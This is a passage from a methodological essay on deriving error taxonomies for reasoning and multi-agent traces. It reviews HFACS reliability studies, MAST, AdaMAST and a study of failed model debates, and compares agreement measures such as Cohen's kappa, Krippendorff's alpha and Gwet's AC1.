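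He treated 0.6 as the threshold for substantial agreement, a demanding standard that required at least 52 of the 58 aviators to give the same answer.

| | Aeroplane accident | Helicopter accident |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Codes chosen by at least half of the aviators | 7 | 10 |
| Of these, codes that reached 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Codes rejected by the majority that reached 0.6 | 72% | 88% |

The high agreement on rejected codes means little. If weather played no part in an accident, everyone can reject all the weather codes at once. Even if aviators each picked 15 of the 147 codes at random, their agreement would average about 0.63 per code, because most of them would leave any given code unselected.

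The low values for chosen codes are more informative, though some are less bad than they sound. In the helicopter accident, 88% of the aviators chose "command oversight inadequate", yet that code scored 0.56, below the threshold. Other codes scored much lower. In the aeroplane accident, 59% of the aviators chose "decision making during operations", which scored 0.01.

O'Connor also had two experts agree on a reference list of codes for each accident. The aviators matched the experts significantly more often than chance on only six of the 21 codes listed for the aeroplane accident and nine of the 26 for the helicopter accident.

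He attributes much of the disagreement to overlapping codes. For instance, the definition of "complacency" mentions "an attitude of overconfidence", and "overconfidence" is a separate code. This isn't the best example, because the aviators could choose as many codes as they liked. In the helicopter accident, 86% chose overconfidence and 80% chose complacency, so at least 66% chose both. His better evidence is that agreement on rejected codes tended to be lower in categories where most aviators had chosen a neighbouring code. He recommends removing or merging at least a third of the codes.

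More experience with the system may not be enough. In *Evaluation of a human factors analysis and classification system* (2010), O'Connor, Walliser and Philips had 22 trained military officers code an incident from an interview with somebody involved. The mean Fleiss' kappa was high, at 0.75, but mainly because the officers agreed about which codes did not apply. On average, only 22.5% of the codes that anyone selected were chosen by at least half of the officers.

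### When somebody else has found the causes

These aviators and officers had to find the causes of an accident and then classify them. Ergai, Cohen and colleagues (2016), in *Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)*, tested only the classification. They gave 125 safety professionals who had just completed two days of training 95 short statements of causes, five for each of the 19 categories, and asked them to choose one category per statement. Ergai's doctoral thesis of the same title (2013) contains the detailed results.

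Krippendorff's alpha was 0.79 for the four levels and 0.67 for the 19 categories. Two weeks later, 59 of the participants repeated the task and the figures were almost the same (0.80 and 0.66). This is the best evidence that people can apply HFACS consistently. The group was large and came from many industries, so a shared office culture is unlikely to explain the agreement.

However, the statements were easier to classify than most real accident reports. Ergai had tested them on ten graduate students and rewritten those that many students got wrong or found ambiguous. That is good practice for a survey, but accident reports don't go through this kind of editing.

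Agreement also varied a lot between categories:

| Category | Alpha |
| --- | --- |
| Physical environment | 0.82 |
| Failure to correct a known problem | 0.82 |
| Perceptual error | 0.72 |
| Skill-based error | 0.56 |
| Decision error | 0.46 |

Decision error had the lowest agreement of all 19 categories, and people often confused it with skill-based error. For one statement, 66% chose decision error and 31% chose skill-based error. According to Ergai, the two differ in how much conscious thought the action required. Panko's objection applies here too, because a one-sentence description of an action rarely shows how much the person was thinking. Rasmussen himself wrote that the boundary between skill-based and rule-based behaviour is not quite distinct and depends on the person's training and attention.

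Another statement describes a forklift driver who underestimated the weight of a container, causing the forklift to tip over. Most participants (73%) called this a perceptual error, but 20% called it a decision error. Ergai admits that the statement lacks the detail needed to decide, but she sees better training as the solution to most of the disagreements. Training could help with some of them. For example, some participants labelled "smoking marijuana during work" by its effect on the worker's mind or body, when in Ergai's view they should have classified the act itself. But training can't supply the information about the driver's thinking that the forklift statement leaves out.

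### The framework or the added codes?

Cohen, Wiegmann and Shappell (2015), in *Evaluating the Reliability of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System*, reviewed 14 papers and concluded that most reported acceptable reliability. Agreement was higher with more training and fewer changes to the original framework. Two of the three reviewers had developed HFACS, which is a possible source of bias.

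In a letter to the journal, Burnham (2017), of the US Air Force Safety Center, objected that the review listed three studies as reliable because of their overall figures, although the researchers had found agreement on the actual causes unacceptable. All three studies, including the two described above, tested the military version. By his count, only six of the 14 papers had examined reliability specifically, and five of those found the system unreliable. He added that the Air Force had stopped using the military version for its less serious ground accidents because of this unreliability.

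Shappell replied that the fine codes "are not HFACS". Organisations write them for their own needs, so poor agreement on 147 codes is weak evidence about the reliability of the 19 categories. He thought it unwise to discard the whole framework when the Air Force could have reduced the number of codes. He and his co-authors had also listed the two-step task, finding causes and then classifying them, among the possible reasons for low agreement.

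Shappell is right that O'Connor's results don't test the original categories, and Burnham's tally leaves out the study by Ergai and colleagues, which had appeared the year before. But the added codes can't fully explain the low agreement. Ergai's thesis describes a 2011 study by Nikki Olsen in which air traffic controllers and human factors specialists used the original categories to classify causes the researcher had already identified. Raw agreement was only about 35%.

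| Study | Codes | Causes already identified? | Training | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| O'Connor | 147 | no | two hours of practice | no widely chosen code reached 0.6 |
| Olsen | 19 | yes | self-study workbook | 34.5% and 36.1% raw agreement |
| Ergai and colleagues | 19 | yes | two-day course | alpha 0.67 (69% raw agreement) |

Olsen's study and the one by Ergai and colleagues had the same number of categories, and both supplied coders with the causes, but raw agreement was about twice as high in Ergai's. Training is the obvious difference, and Ergai and colleagues suggest it as the reason, but the studies differed in other ways too. Olsen had seven coders, all working on air traffic control incidents, while Ergai and colleagues used statements they had edited for clarity.

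### What carries over to reasoning traces

Agreement depends on which categories a taxonomy uses at least as much as on how many it has. Ergai's participants agreed 85% of the time on the four levels and 69% on the 19 categories. Some of that increase is automatic, because merging categories can never lower raw agreement. The rise in alpha from 0.67 to 0.79 is better evidence that fewer categories help, since alpha corrects for chance agreement. But within the same 19 categories, agreement was high on "physical environment" and low on "decision error". Anyone building a taxonomy for reasoning traces should therefore look for the categories that annotators confuse and merge those first. A two-level scheme makes this easy, because researchers can report the broad level whenever agreement on the fine one is poor.

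Researchers should also say how they trained their annotators. O'Connor notes that earlier HFACS studies with good agreement gave people 10 to 16 hours of instruction, compared with two hours in his own study. If annotators need a two-day course to agree on a set of categories, another team that downloads only the codebook will probably get worse results. Publishing the training examples along with the codebook would help.

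The most useful lesson is to measure whether annotators find the same errors separately from whether they classify them the same way. Suppose two annotators read the same traces and each marks ten errors. They have six errors in common and give five of those the same category, so agreement on categories is 83%. But they marked 14 different errors between them, and only five of the 14 (36%) have the same label from both. Reporting only the first figure would make the labels look much more reliable than they are.

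People miss many errors, even when they look at every line. Panko reports that individual inspectors find 40% to 60% of the errors in software and 50% to 60% of those that researchers plant in spreadsheets. The rate depends heavily on the kind of error. By his rough estimates, inspectors find 85% to 99% of typing and pointing errors, about half of wrong formulas, and almost none of the errors in the overall model, such as omissions.

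If annotators of traces are similar, this distorts the counts for each category. Suppose a set of traces contains equal numbers of wrong calculations and omitted conditions, and annotators find 90% of the wrong calculations but only 30% of the omitted conditions. Calculation errors will then seem three times as common, however well the annotators agree on the categories.

*Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) separates identifying errors from categorizing them. Its categories apply to passages already labelled as errors, and each passage gets one main fault. In *RuleTrek*, annotators choose the decisive error and its category in a single judgement, so if two labels differ, the annotators may have disagreed about either.

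The safest procedure is probably to have annotators mark errors independently, pool all their marks, and then have everyone classify the whole pool without seeing each other's labels. The options should include "not an error", so that people don't have to invent a category for steps they think are fine. Classifying only the errors everybody found would be quicker, but it would inflate agreement, as discarding contested cases would.

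## Deriving categories from the traces and checking what they leave out

None of the three sources of borrowed categories suits every error in a trace, so a team may prefer to build categories from its own traces. But errors that were absent from the sample or that nobody noticed may then have no category, and the team can't tell from the finished list that they are missing.

### From notes to categories

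Annotators read a sample of traces without a list of categories and describe each error in a few words of their own, a method social scientists call open coding. They group similar descriptions, define each group, and try the definitions on traces they haven't read before. The team adds a category if several errors fit none of the existing ones, and merges two categories if annotators keep confusing them.

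Grouping takes the most judgement. Suppose the notes from the pen trace and one other trace read:

- "counts half a group of pens as a full one"
- "2.1 buses needed, so orders 2"
- "gives 7 × 3 as 24"
- "no source for the claim about tax"

One team might group the first two as "rounds in the wrong direction". Another might file both under "conclusion does not follow from the stated result", along with many errors unrelated to rounding. A developer learns more about what to fix from the narrow category, but it is only worth having if enough errors belong in it.

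Halim, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Study on Thinking Patterns of Large Reasoning Models in Code Generation*, followed this procedure and described it clearly enough to copy, although they labelled kinds of reasoning rather than errors. They collected 1,150 traces from five models on 230 programming tasks. Two experienced programmers read 725 of them, attached short phrases to sentences or longer passages, and grouped the phrases, returning to the traces as they went. They then independently labelled the other 425 traces and put any they couldn't classify in a temporary "Pending" category. Cohen's kappa was 0.71. The pending traces led to one new category, "style check", bringing the total to 15.

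Holding back 425 traces was a good decision because both the kappa and the pending cases come from traces that had not shaped the categories. But the two people who tested the categories had also developed them, so, as with CodeTracer, the kappa doesn't show how well outsiders would agree.

The choice of sample also limits which categories can emerge. For *Failure as a Process* (2026), Zhao, Li and colleagues studied command-line coding agents by running 240 tasks on 21 combinations of model and agent software. Of the 5,040 expected runs, 1,197 ended abnormally or never finished, mostly because of infrastructure problems. The researchers excluded these runs, then kept only 89 tasks so that they could compare all the systems on the same work. Both decisions make sense for a study of agent behaviour. However, the root causes come from 1,184 failed runs, so they can't include whatever crashed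 the excluded runs and may not include errors typical of the other 151 tasks.

Annotators in that study also started from a draft, in which a language model proposed labels and evidence for each run. Two people then reviewed the whole run and finalised every label. Starting from a draft saves a lot of time, but reviewers may overlook errors it doesn't mention, so it is riskier when the aim is to discover categories than when the categories already exist.

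Starting from a prepared list is faster and makes results easier to compare with earlier work. However, it directs attention to the errors on the list. Free description avoids this, but it takes longer and produces notes that are hard to count. Many researchers therefore combine both methods, fixing a few broad categories in advance and deriving the finer ones from traces.

### MAST: agreement among experts

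MAST (2025), the multi-agent taxonomy that had no category for most of the GitHub failures described earlier, came from about 150 traces. Six expert annotators took part, and the project covered seven multi-agent systems. The taxonomy has 14 failure modes in three groups. *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026), which applies MAST to other systems, summarises the groups as follows:

- system design: for example, an agent violates its role or has no rule for when to stop;
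- misalignment between agents: for example, one agent ignores what another has said;
- verification: the agents check their results badly or not at all.

The kappa of 0.88 came from repeated agreement studies in which annotators labelled traces, compared their labels and revised the taxonomy. It therefore measures agreement among experts after this process had brought their definitions closer together.

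MAST's kappa doesn't measure coverage. An error outside the 14 modes can't cause disagreement about which mode it belongs to, and kappa may even rise when annotators agree that none of the modes applies. MAST's very high agreement is therefore consistent with its poor coverage of the GitHub failures.

### Pitre and colleagues: 3,211 failed debates

In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) used language models to do most of the reading. They ran 7,300 debates on subjects including finance, medicine, ethics and programming. In each debate, several models answered a question, saw each other's answers and revised their own. The researchers built their taxonomy from the 3,211 debates that lasted more than one round and ended with a wrong answer.

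1. The researchers fixed six broad categories: reasoning, communication, consensus, recovery, coordination, and use of tools or evidence.
2. A model summarised each debate and gave it three to eight tags, with evidence for each.
3. The model assigned the tags to the broad categories and left poor fits unassigned.
4. It proposed five or six finer labels for each broad category from a sample of 50 tags, and the researchers edited these.
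5. A program clustered the unassigned tags by similarity. A second model decided whether each cluster matched an existing label, needed a new one or was too mixed to use.
6. The researchers subdivided any label that had more than 600 tags.

Model fees for the whole project, including the debates, were only about $38 to $50, excluding the cost of the university's own computers. By comparison, people needed about 62 hours to annotate the 170 agent runs in AgentRx.

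However, the descriptions were less free than in ordinary open coding. The step 2 instructions gave the model ten examples of good tags, including "premature consensus", "answer drift" and "failed recovery". All three appear in the final taxonomy with little or no change, and premature consensus is its second most common label, found in 59.6% of the failed debates. Agents may agree too early that often, but a model that had not seen the phrase might have divided the failures differently. The step 3 instructions also barred the model from inventing new broad categories, so the traces could add detail to the researchers' outline but not change it.

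The paper gives inconsistent label counts. The main text gives 24 labels below the six broad categories and 11 at the lowest level, while the appendix on sample size gives 11 and 26. The correct counts are in the full list in another appendix, which has 26 labels, three of which are divided into 11 finer ones. The total is 6 + 26 + 11 = 43 categories, the number the researchers used in one of their checks on the taxonomy's structure. The 24 is probably left over from an earlier version.

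Some of the 26 labels are very rare. "Sycophancy", defined as agreeing with another agent or the majority instead of evaluating a claim independently, applies to only one of 3,211 debates. But "social convergence without verification", one of the 11 finer labels, covers agents that agree because others agree, and it applies to 1,053 debates. The sycophancy label is therefore probably rare only because this other label covers most of the same behavior. Before treating a rare category as a rare error, a team should check whether a more common category has a similar definition.

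### AdaMAST: a new taxonomy for every system

Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues (2026), in *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them*, argue that no fixed list can anticipate the failures of every system. Some of them had worked on MAST. Their method, AdaMAST, has a language model write a separate taxonomy for each system from its traces. Only three broad groups are fixed, and each corresponds to a different kind of repair:

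- system-level failures, for which a developer would repair the software around the agents;
- role-specific failures, for which a developer would change one agent's role, such as the checker's;
- domain-specific failures, for which a developer would supply knowledge about the task.

The model first identifies the domain and the agents' roles, then proposes categories (called codes) for each group. Role-specific codes come entirely from the traces. For the other two groups, the model starts with codes for failures that are common in general and keeps only those it finds evidence for in the traces. AdaMAST therefore also combines a prepared list with open coding, but a model prepares the list.

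Next, the model removes duplicate codes and codes that have no evidence. Across 203 taxonomies, the median number of codes fell from 24 in the first proposal to 20 in the final version. The number grew in 15 taxonomies because the last check had found gaps.

A taxonomy must then pass an agreement test. Four model annotators label five traces that the model that wrote the taxonomy has not used. They look for errors independently and keep those that at least two of them support. They then assign each error to a broad area and a code, with limited discussion of the codes. The taxonomy passes if the mean kappa between pairs of annotators is at least 0.75 for broad areas and coverage is at least 0.70. Otherwise, the system merges, adds or relabels codes and tries again on five more traces, for up to five rounds.

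Cemri and colleagues say that passing shows annotators use the codes consistently, not that the codes are correct, and they check correctness separately with expert labels. The test is fairly lenient even for consistency. The threshold applies to broad areas, so annotators could often disagree about individual codes and still pass. Five traces also give a very noisy kappa, and a taxonomy needs to pass only once. If a mediocre taxonomy had a 20% chance of passing any given round by luck, its chance of passing at least one of five rounds would be 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. This ignores the revisions between rounds, which should help. Testing the final version once more, on a larger set of new traces, would remove most of this problem.

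The coverage requirement is lenient too. At 0.70, a taxonomy could apparently pass with almost a third of the errors outside its codes.

### Describing errors before seeing the categories

A good way to test coverage is to have people describe errors before they see the taxonomy. Pitre and colleagues took 200 random failed debates and had three annotators describe what went wrong in each. They then matched the descriptions to the taxonomy's labels. Of the errors described, 93.4% fitted a fine label and 98.1% fitted a broad category. The annotators saw the taxonomy and applied it themselves only afterwards.

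The order matters because people who already know the labels tend to describe errors in those terms. It matters especially here because the model that tagged the debates had seen example labels and the human annotators had not.

These results are encouraging, but they probably overstate how well the taxonomy covers new traces. The researchers built it from all 3,211 failed debates, so the 200 test debates almost certainly helped to shape it. A stricter test would hold some debates back, as Halim and colleagues did with their 425 traces.

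People can also be too generous when matching descriptions to labels. A note such as "they gave up on the right answer" could fit premature consensus, answer drift or an ignored correction, and someone who wants the taxonomy to succeed will nearly always find a label that is close enough. It would be better for two people who didn't build the taxonomy to match the descriptions independently, with "no match" as an option.

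This test also misses errors that nobody notices. If annotators overlook most omissions, as Panko's spreadsheet inspectors did, a taxonomy with no category for omissions could still score well.

Coverage scores can measure different things. Pitre and colleagues also report a coverage score of 1.000, which measures whether the debates under each broader category fall under at least one of its subcategories, according to the labels the pipeline itself assigned. This is a useful check on the taxonomy's structure, but it does not show whether the taxonomy misses errors. At the lowest level, the instructions forbade the model to answer "other" or "unmapped", so it had no way to report a gap there.

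### The "other" category

Once a taxonomy is in use, an "other" category is the easiest way to keep checking its coverage. Annotators should add a short description whenever they use it, so that the team can look for errors that belong together. "Style check" came out of the pending cases this way. Ambiguous errors need a separate label because adding categories won't resolve them.

The size of the "other" category is informative only if annotators are willing to use it. When a model labelled errors in 500 successful debates for Pitre and colleagues, it left 0.6% of the errors without a label. Of the errors that people had described in failed debates, 6.6% fitted none of the fine-grained labels. The debates and methods differed, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but a model may be more inclined than a person to pick the nearest label when none fits.

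Vague categories such as "careless" also keep "other" small, so a team should check agreement as well as coverage. If agreement on a category falls after the team widens its definition to take in more errors, the team should probably have added a new category instead.

### How many traces are enough?

An error that occurs in 1% of traces is absent from any one random trace with probability 0.99. The probability that it is absent from all of 100 independent traces is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. To have a 95% chance of including it at least once, we need the smallest n for which 0.99ⁿ is below 0.05, which is 299. The same calculation works for other frequencies:

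| Share of traces with the error | Chance that 100 traces don't include it | Traces needed for a 95% chance of including it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 0.6% | 59 |
| 1% | 37% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 2,995 |

For rare errors, the number in the last column is roughly 3 divided by the share. MAST was developed from about 150 traces, and a sample of that size has a 22% chance of containing no example of an error that occurs in 1% of traces.

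These are minimum numbers, for three reasons. First, annotators miss errors. If they notice this one only half the time, they need about 600 traces. Second, one example is a weak basis for a definition. A 95% chance of at least three examples requires about 630 traces, even if annotators notice every one. Third, traces are often related. Halim and colleagues read 725 traces, but these came from five models working on the same 145 tasks. If a behaviour occurred only in response to one of the 230 tasks, the chance that this task was not among the 145 was 85/230, or 37%. Reading traces from more models would not have reduced that chance.

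Researchers often use a saturation curve to judge whether they have read enough traces. The curve shows how many categories have appeared after a given number of traces, and if it flattens, further reading probably won't add many more. Pitre and colleagues drew random samples of different sizes from their failed debates and counted how many of the 26 labels appeared in each. The last column below is calculated from the number of debates they list for each label.

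| Debates sampled | Labels found | Expected from the labels' frequencies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 80.8% | 83% |
| 200 | 91.9% | 91% |
| 500 | 95.4% | 95% |
| 2,000 | 99.2% | 99% |

The close match shows that this kind of curve summarizes how common the 26 labels are. It has to reach 100% when the sample includes all 3,211 debates, and a category missing from the final list can't affect it. The curve suggests that 50 debates would have produced most of the same labels, which is useful for planning, but it isn't evidence of full coverage. Coding new traces in batches and recording how many new categories each batch required would produce a more convincing curve.

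Finding most kinds of error takes much longer than finding the kinds that account for most errors. In several of the taxonomies that AdaMAST produced, the most frequent fifth of the codes accounted for about 60% to 80% of all labels. Cemri and colleagues also built taxonomies for one set of mathematics problems from 5, 10, 20 and 40 traces and got 13, 17, 16 and 21 codes. The list showed no sign of being complete at 40 traces, but the five-trace version was as useful as any other for improving an agent. That comparison used only 30 test problems, so it can't rule out a modest benefit from reading more traces.

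A small sample is enough for a developer to start choosing what to fix first, but not for someone concerned about harm, because a rare error such as deleting a production database may matter more than all the common ones. Random sampling is an inefficient way to find such errors, so it makes sense to also search incident reports and user complaints, and to leave the cases found that way out when calculating how often each category occurs.

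### Shared or local categories

If every team derives its own categories, the categories will fit, but nobody can compare the results. To measure how much such taxonomies differ, Cemri and colleagues calculated the Jaccard overlap between each pair of taxonomies for six kinds of task, including competitive programming, science questions and a simulated marketplace. Jaccard overlap is the number of codes in both taxonomies divided by the number of different codes in the two combined. The average was 0.14, which is what two taxonomies of 20 codes each would score if they had five in common. Cemri and colleagues take this as evidence that a fixed checklist is not enough.

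Part of this low overlap arises because AdaMAST is designed to produce codes specific to the domain and the agents' roles. The taxonomies for science questions and for the marketplace share the same six system-level codes, but they contain 16 and 14 codes in total, so if they share no others, their overlap is only 6/24, or 0.25. The overlap of 0.14 between different domains also needs a baseline, because two taxonomies built from different traces of the same system would not match perfectly either. If their overlap were 0.3, say, 0.14 would be much less striking.

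When Cemri and colleagues compared only broad families of failure, such as loops, format violations and running out of context, the overlap rose to 0.50. Systems seem to have a fair amount in common at that level.

They also compared MAST with the local taxonomies as sources of feedback for agents. In the two tests on software bugs, the agent paused at set points to check its work against a list of failures. In the mathematics test, an automated search redesigned a team of agents using diagnoses of failed attempts.

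| Task | Without a taxonomy | MAST | Local taxonomy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 software bugs, SWE-agent | 60% | 68% | 70% |
| 50 software bugs, Claude Code (three runs) | 64.0% | 67.3% | 70.7% |
| 655 Olympiad mathematics problems | 87.9% | 89.5% | 91.9% |

The local taxonomy did best each time, but not by much. In the first row, the difference between 68% and 70% is one bug. In that row and in the mathematics test, the agents without a taxonomy received free-text criticism instead. The first row's gain from 60% to 68% therefore suggests that a list of named failures can help even if it comes from other systems. In another experiment, a model used failure codes to choose the best of five attempts at a task. Codes written for other domains worked about as well as codes written for that benchmark, although the selection method could compensate for unhelpful codes by relying on other features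 of the traces.

These results are about improving agents, where an approximate label may be good enough, but describing failures requires a closer fit. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tries to classify three failures under MAST, all from agent teams that estimate probabilities. Two fit, but the third, in which the agents settled on a midpoint between their estimates, has only a nearest mode and no clean match. If annotators often have to use the nearest mode, their counts will look comparable with other people's but measure something different.

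A sensible compromise is to derive fine categories locally, place them under a few broad shared ones, and publish how they correspond to an existing taxonomy. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) does this for teams of agents that each have private information and represent different people. It lists the nearest MAST mode, if any, for each of its own failure modes and describes the relation between the two:

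- shared: the failure occurs in both settings;
- sharper: MAST has a similar mode, but the failure is more acute here;
- reframed: the mode means something different once an agent represents a particular person;
- native: MAST has no equivalent.

It also lists three MAST modes that have no equivalent in the new setting, such as losing the conversation history, because they require the agents to share one process. This is much more informative than just claiming that a taxonomy extends MAST, and other researchers can check it line by line.

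Local categories are also harder to compare over time. During the search on Olympiad problems, AdaMAST revised its taxonomy as the agents changed, and the number of codes fell from 36 to 16. That kept the list relevant, but a drop in recorded errors between two versions could come from better agents or from the removal of a code. A team that revises its categories should label the same old traces with both versions to see how much of a change comes from the new definitions.

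## Measuring agreement between annotators

A team has to check that annotators apply its categories the same way, whether it borrowed the categories or derived its own. The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items to which two annotators give the same label. It is easy to understand, but it can be high even if the annotators are guessing. If two annotators each picked 90 out of 100 traces at random and labeled them "error", they would both say "error" on about 81 traces (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81) and both say "no error" on about one (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01). They would agree on about 82% of the traces by chance.

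Chance-corrected measures subtract this expected agreement and divide by the most that the annotators could have gained over it:

(observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

If the two annotators agreed on 91 traces, the result would be (0.91 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement. The expected agreement depends on an assumption about how people guess, which differs among the common measures.

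### Four measures

In the formulas below, Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ the expected agreement.

Cohen's kappa is for two annotators who both label every trace. It assumes that each would guess according to their own habits. If the first annotator puts a share aₖ of the traces in category k, and the second puts a share bₖ there, then

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) ÷ (1 − Pₑ), with Pₑ = Σ aₖbₖ

Fleiss' kappa allows more annotators, as long as every trace gets the same number of labels, n. The agreement on one trace is the share of pairs of annotators who match:

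Σ nₖ(nₖ − 1) ÷ [n(n − 1)]

Here nₖ is the number of annotators who chose category k. If two out of three annotators choose "arithmetic error" and the third chooses something else, the agreement is (2 × 1) ÷ (3 × 2) = 1/3, because one of the three pairs matches. Pₒ is the average of this agreement over all traces. Pₑ = Σ pₖ², where pₖ is category k's share of all annotators' labels pooled together. The rest of the formula is the same as Cohen's.

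Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − Dₒ ÷ Dₑ

When no labels are missing and the categories are unordered, Dₒ is the share of pairs of labels on the same trace that differ. Dₑ is the share that would differ if we drew pairs at random from all the labels in the study. For ordered categories, we use the distance between the two labels instead of just whether they differ. With squared distances, confusing "minor" with "severe" counts four times as much as confusing "minor" with "moderate".

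Gwet's AC1, named after the statistician Kilem Gwet, has the same form as kappa but a different expected agreement. With K categories,

Pₑ = Σ pₖ(1 − pₖ) ÷ (K − 1)

When one category dominates, this Pₑ gets smaller, while kappa's gets larger. The two measures can therefore differ a lot when an error is very rare or very common.

| Measure | Annotators | Missing labels | Ordered categories |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
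| Cohen's kappa | two | no | yes, in a weighted version |
| Fleiss' kappa | two or more | no | no |
| Krippendorff's alpha | two or more | yes, if a trace has at least two labels | yes |
| Gwet's AC1 | two or more | yes | yes, in a version called AC2 |

Missing labels are common in trace annotation because reading a trace takes a long time. Zapf, Castell and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data*, simulated three annotation studies and deleted half of the labels at random. Alpha stayed within 1% of its true value. Fleiss' kappa, which excludes every item with a missing label, was about 25% too low.

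When every annotator labels every trace, the choice between kappa and alpha matters little. The two can still differ, because alpha estimates chance agreement from the annotators' pooled labels, while Cohen's kappa uses each annotator's labels separately. If one annotator finds errors in 60 of 100 traces, the other finds them in 40, and they agree on 70 traces, kappa is 0.42 and alpha is 0.40. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to choosing agreement measures, is therefore not quite right that alpha equals Cohen's kappa when two annotators label everything.

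### One set of labels, three results

Suppose two annotators each give 100 traces one of 14 categories, the number in MAST, and choose the same category for 50. Most people would say that they agree half the time. But we can also treat each trace as 14 yes-or-no questions, one per category, which gives 1,400 cells:

- Both say yes in 50 cells, one for each trace on which they agree.
- One says yes and the other no in 100 cells, two for each trace on which they disagree.
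- Both say no in the remaining 1,250 cells.

Raw agreement is now (50 + 1,250) ÷ 1,400 = 92.9%.

For kappa, each annotator says yes in 100 of the 1,400 cells, or 7.14%, and no in the other 92.86%. So

Pₑ = 0.0714² + 0.9286² = 0.867

κ = (0.929 − 0.867) ÷ (1 − 0.867) = 0.46

For AC1 there are two options, yes and no, so K − 1 = 1 and

Pₑ = 0.0714 × 0.9286 + 0.9286 × 0.0714 = 0.133

AC1 = (0.929 − 0.133) ÷ (1 − 0.133) = 0.92

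A paper could accurately report agreement on these labels as 50%, 92.9%, 0.46 or 0.92. The two high figures, 92.9% and 0.92, come from the 1,250 cells in which both annotators said no. When two annotators each choose one of 14 categories, neither chooses at least 12 of them, and each of those counts as an agreement. The following table shows how the figures change if the annotators match on fewer traces.

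| Traces with the same category | Raw agreement on cells | Kappa | AC1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 92.9% | 0.46 | 0.92 |
| 7 (about what random choices would give) | 86.7% | 0.00 | 0.85 |
| 0 | 85.7% | −0.08 | 0.84 |

Two people who never chose the same category would still get an AC1 of 0.84.

Splitting the labels into cells causes this, not AC1 itself. If we use the 100 original labels and assume that both annotators used all 14 categories equally often, Pₑ is 1/14 for both measures and both equal 0.46. When each trace has only one label, there is no good reason to split the labels into cells.

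When a trace can have several labels, annotations are naturally recorded as one cell per trace and category, which makes it harder to keep unused categories from inflating agreement. *Multi-Label Agreement* (Menzner and Leidner, 2026) gives a small example in which three annotators marked four news sentences for 31 kinds of bias. A kappa-type coefficient was 0.232 and AC1 was 0.903. Nobody had used 20 of the 31 categories, and removing those left the kappa-type coefficient unchanged but lowered AC1 to 0.646 and raw agreement from 91% to 76%. A team could therefore raise its AC1 by adding categories that never apply.

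### Which correction is right for rare categories?

Kappa can be zero even when annotators agree on most items. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of how people describe AI harms on social media, pairs of annotators checked the output of each stage of an automated pipeline. They judged most of it correct, and kappa fell to 0.000 in some samples despite high raw agreement. This had to happen wherever one annotator always gave the same answer. If the first annotator says "correct" every time and the second says it 95% of the time, they agree on 95% of items, but the agreement expected by chance is also 1 × 0.95 = 95%, so kappa is 0.

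Statisticians call this the kappa paradox. In *Constructing Agreement Coefficients*, Gwet presents AC1 as a "paradox-resistant" alternative. *A comparison of Cohen’s Kappa and Gwet’s AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability* (Wongpakaran et al., 2013) also favours AC1, based on diagnoses of personality disorders in 67 patients. However, Gwet was one of the researchers.

A kappa of 0 is reasonable when an annotator labels every item "correct". The annotator may be careful or may not be reading, and we can't tell which from the labels, because the sample contains too few incorrect items to test whether annotators can recognise one. Adding more incorrect items is a better remedy than changing the formula.

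Kappa is undefined when all the raters put every item in the same category, because the formula becomes 0 ÷ 0. In every other case, perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1. *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.00 for a criterion on which the raters agreed about all 14 models. The entry should have been "undefined", since a reader could take 0.00 for evidence of bad labelling.

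The main objection to AC1 is that it can be high when annotators agree only by chance. Menzner and Leidner simulated annotators who each answered yes at random to 20% of the questions. The kappa-type coefficient was about 0, as it should be, but AC1 was 0.53. If the annotators answered yes to only 5% of the questions, the AC1 formula would give 0.90.

A second calculation shows how each measure scores annotators who are competent but sometimes wrong. Suppose two annotators check traces for one kind of error, and each independently gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, whether or not the error is present.

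| Traces with the error | Raw agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 82% | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 20% | 82% | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| 5% | 82% | 0.25 | 0.76 |

Kappa falls as the error becomes rarer, even though the annotators are equally accurate in every row. This fall is a useful warning, and AC1's rise is misleading, because a larger share of the marks are wrong when the error is rare. In the last row, 50 of 1,000 traces contain the error. An annotator correctly marks 45 of them but also wrongly marks 95 of the other 950, so only 45 of the 140 marks, or 32%, are right. Anyone who used these marks to study the error would mostly be reading traces that don't contain it.

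Real annotators probably make fewer false alarms about rare errors than this. Agreement on absence can also be valuable. Menzner and Leidner give the example of aircraft engineers working through a checklist of defects, where an empty box means someone looked and found nothing. For such a checklist, AC1 or raw agreement is defensible.

Annotators of reasoning traces seldom work that way. With a long list of error categories, they look for what is wrong and leave the rest blank, and a blank may only mean that the category didn't come to mind. Kappa or alpha is therefore the better default for an error taxonomy. It helps to add positive agreement, which ignores the cells where both annotators said no:

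2 × (both yes) ÷ [2 × (both yes) + (only one yes)]

In the 14-category example, this is 100 ÷ 200 = 50%, which matches the common-sense answer.

### One figure or several

An average agreement score can hide a category that annotators apply inconsistently. In *The Collaboration Tax* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026), four experts each answered four yes-or-no questions about 100 conversations between pairs of AI agents.

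| Question | Fleiss' kappa | Range over pairs of experts (Cohen's kappa) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Can every claim be traced to something an agent was given? | 0.40 | 0.31 to 0.49 |
| Did an agent ask its partner for a specific fact? | 0.65 | 0.47 to 0.77 |
| Did the agents combine their information before deciding? | 0.69 | 0.61 to 0.83 |
| Did the receiving agent rework the answer before accepting it? | 0.57 | 0.37 to 0.70 |

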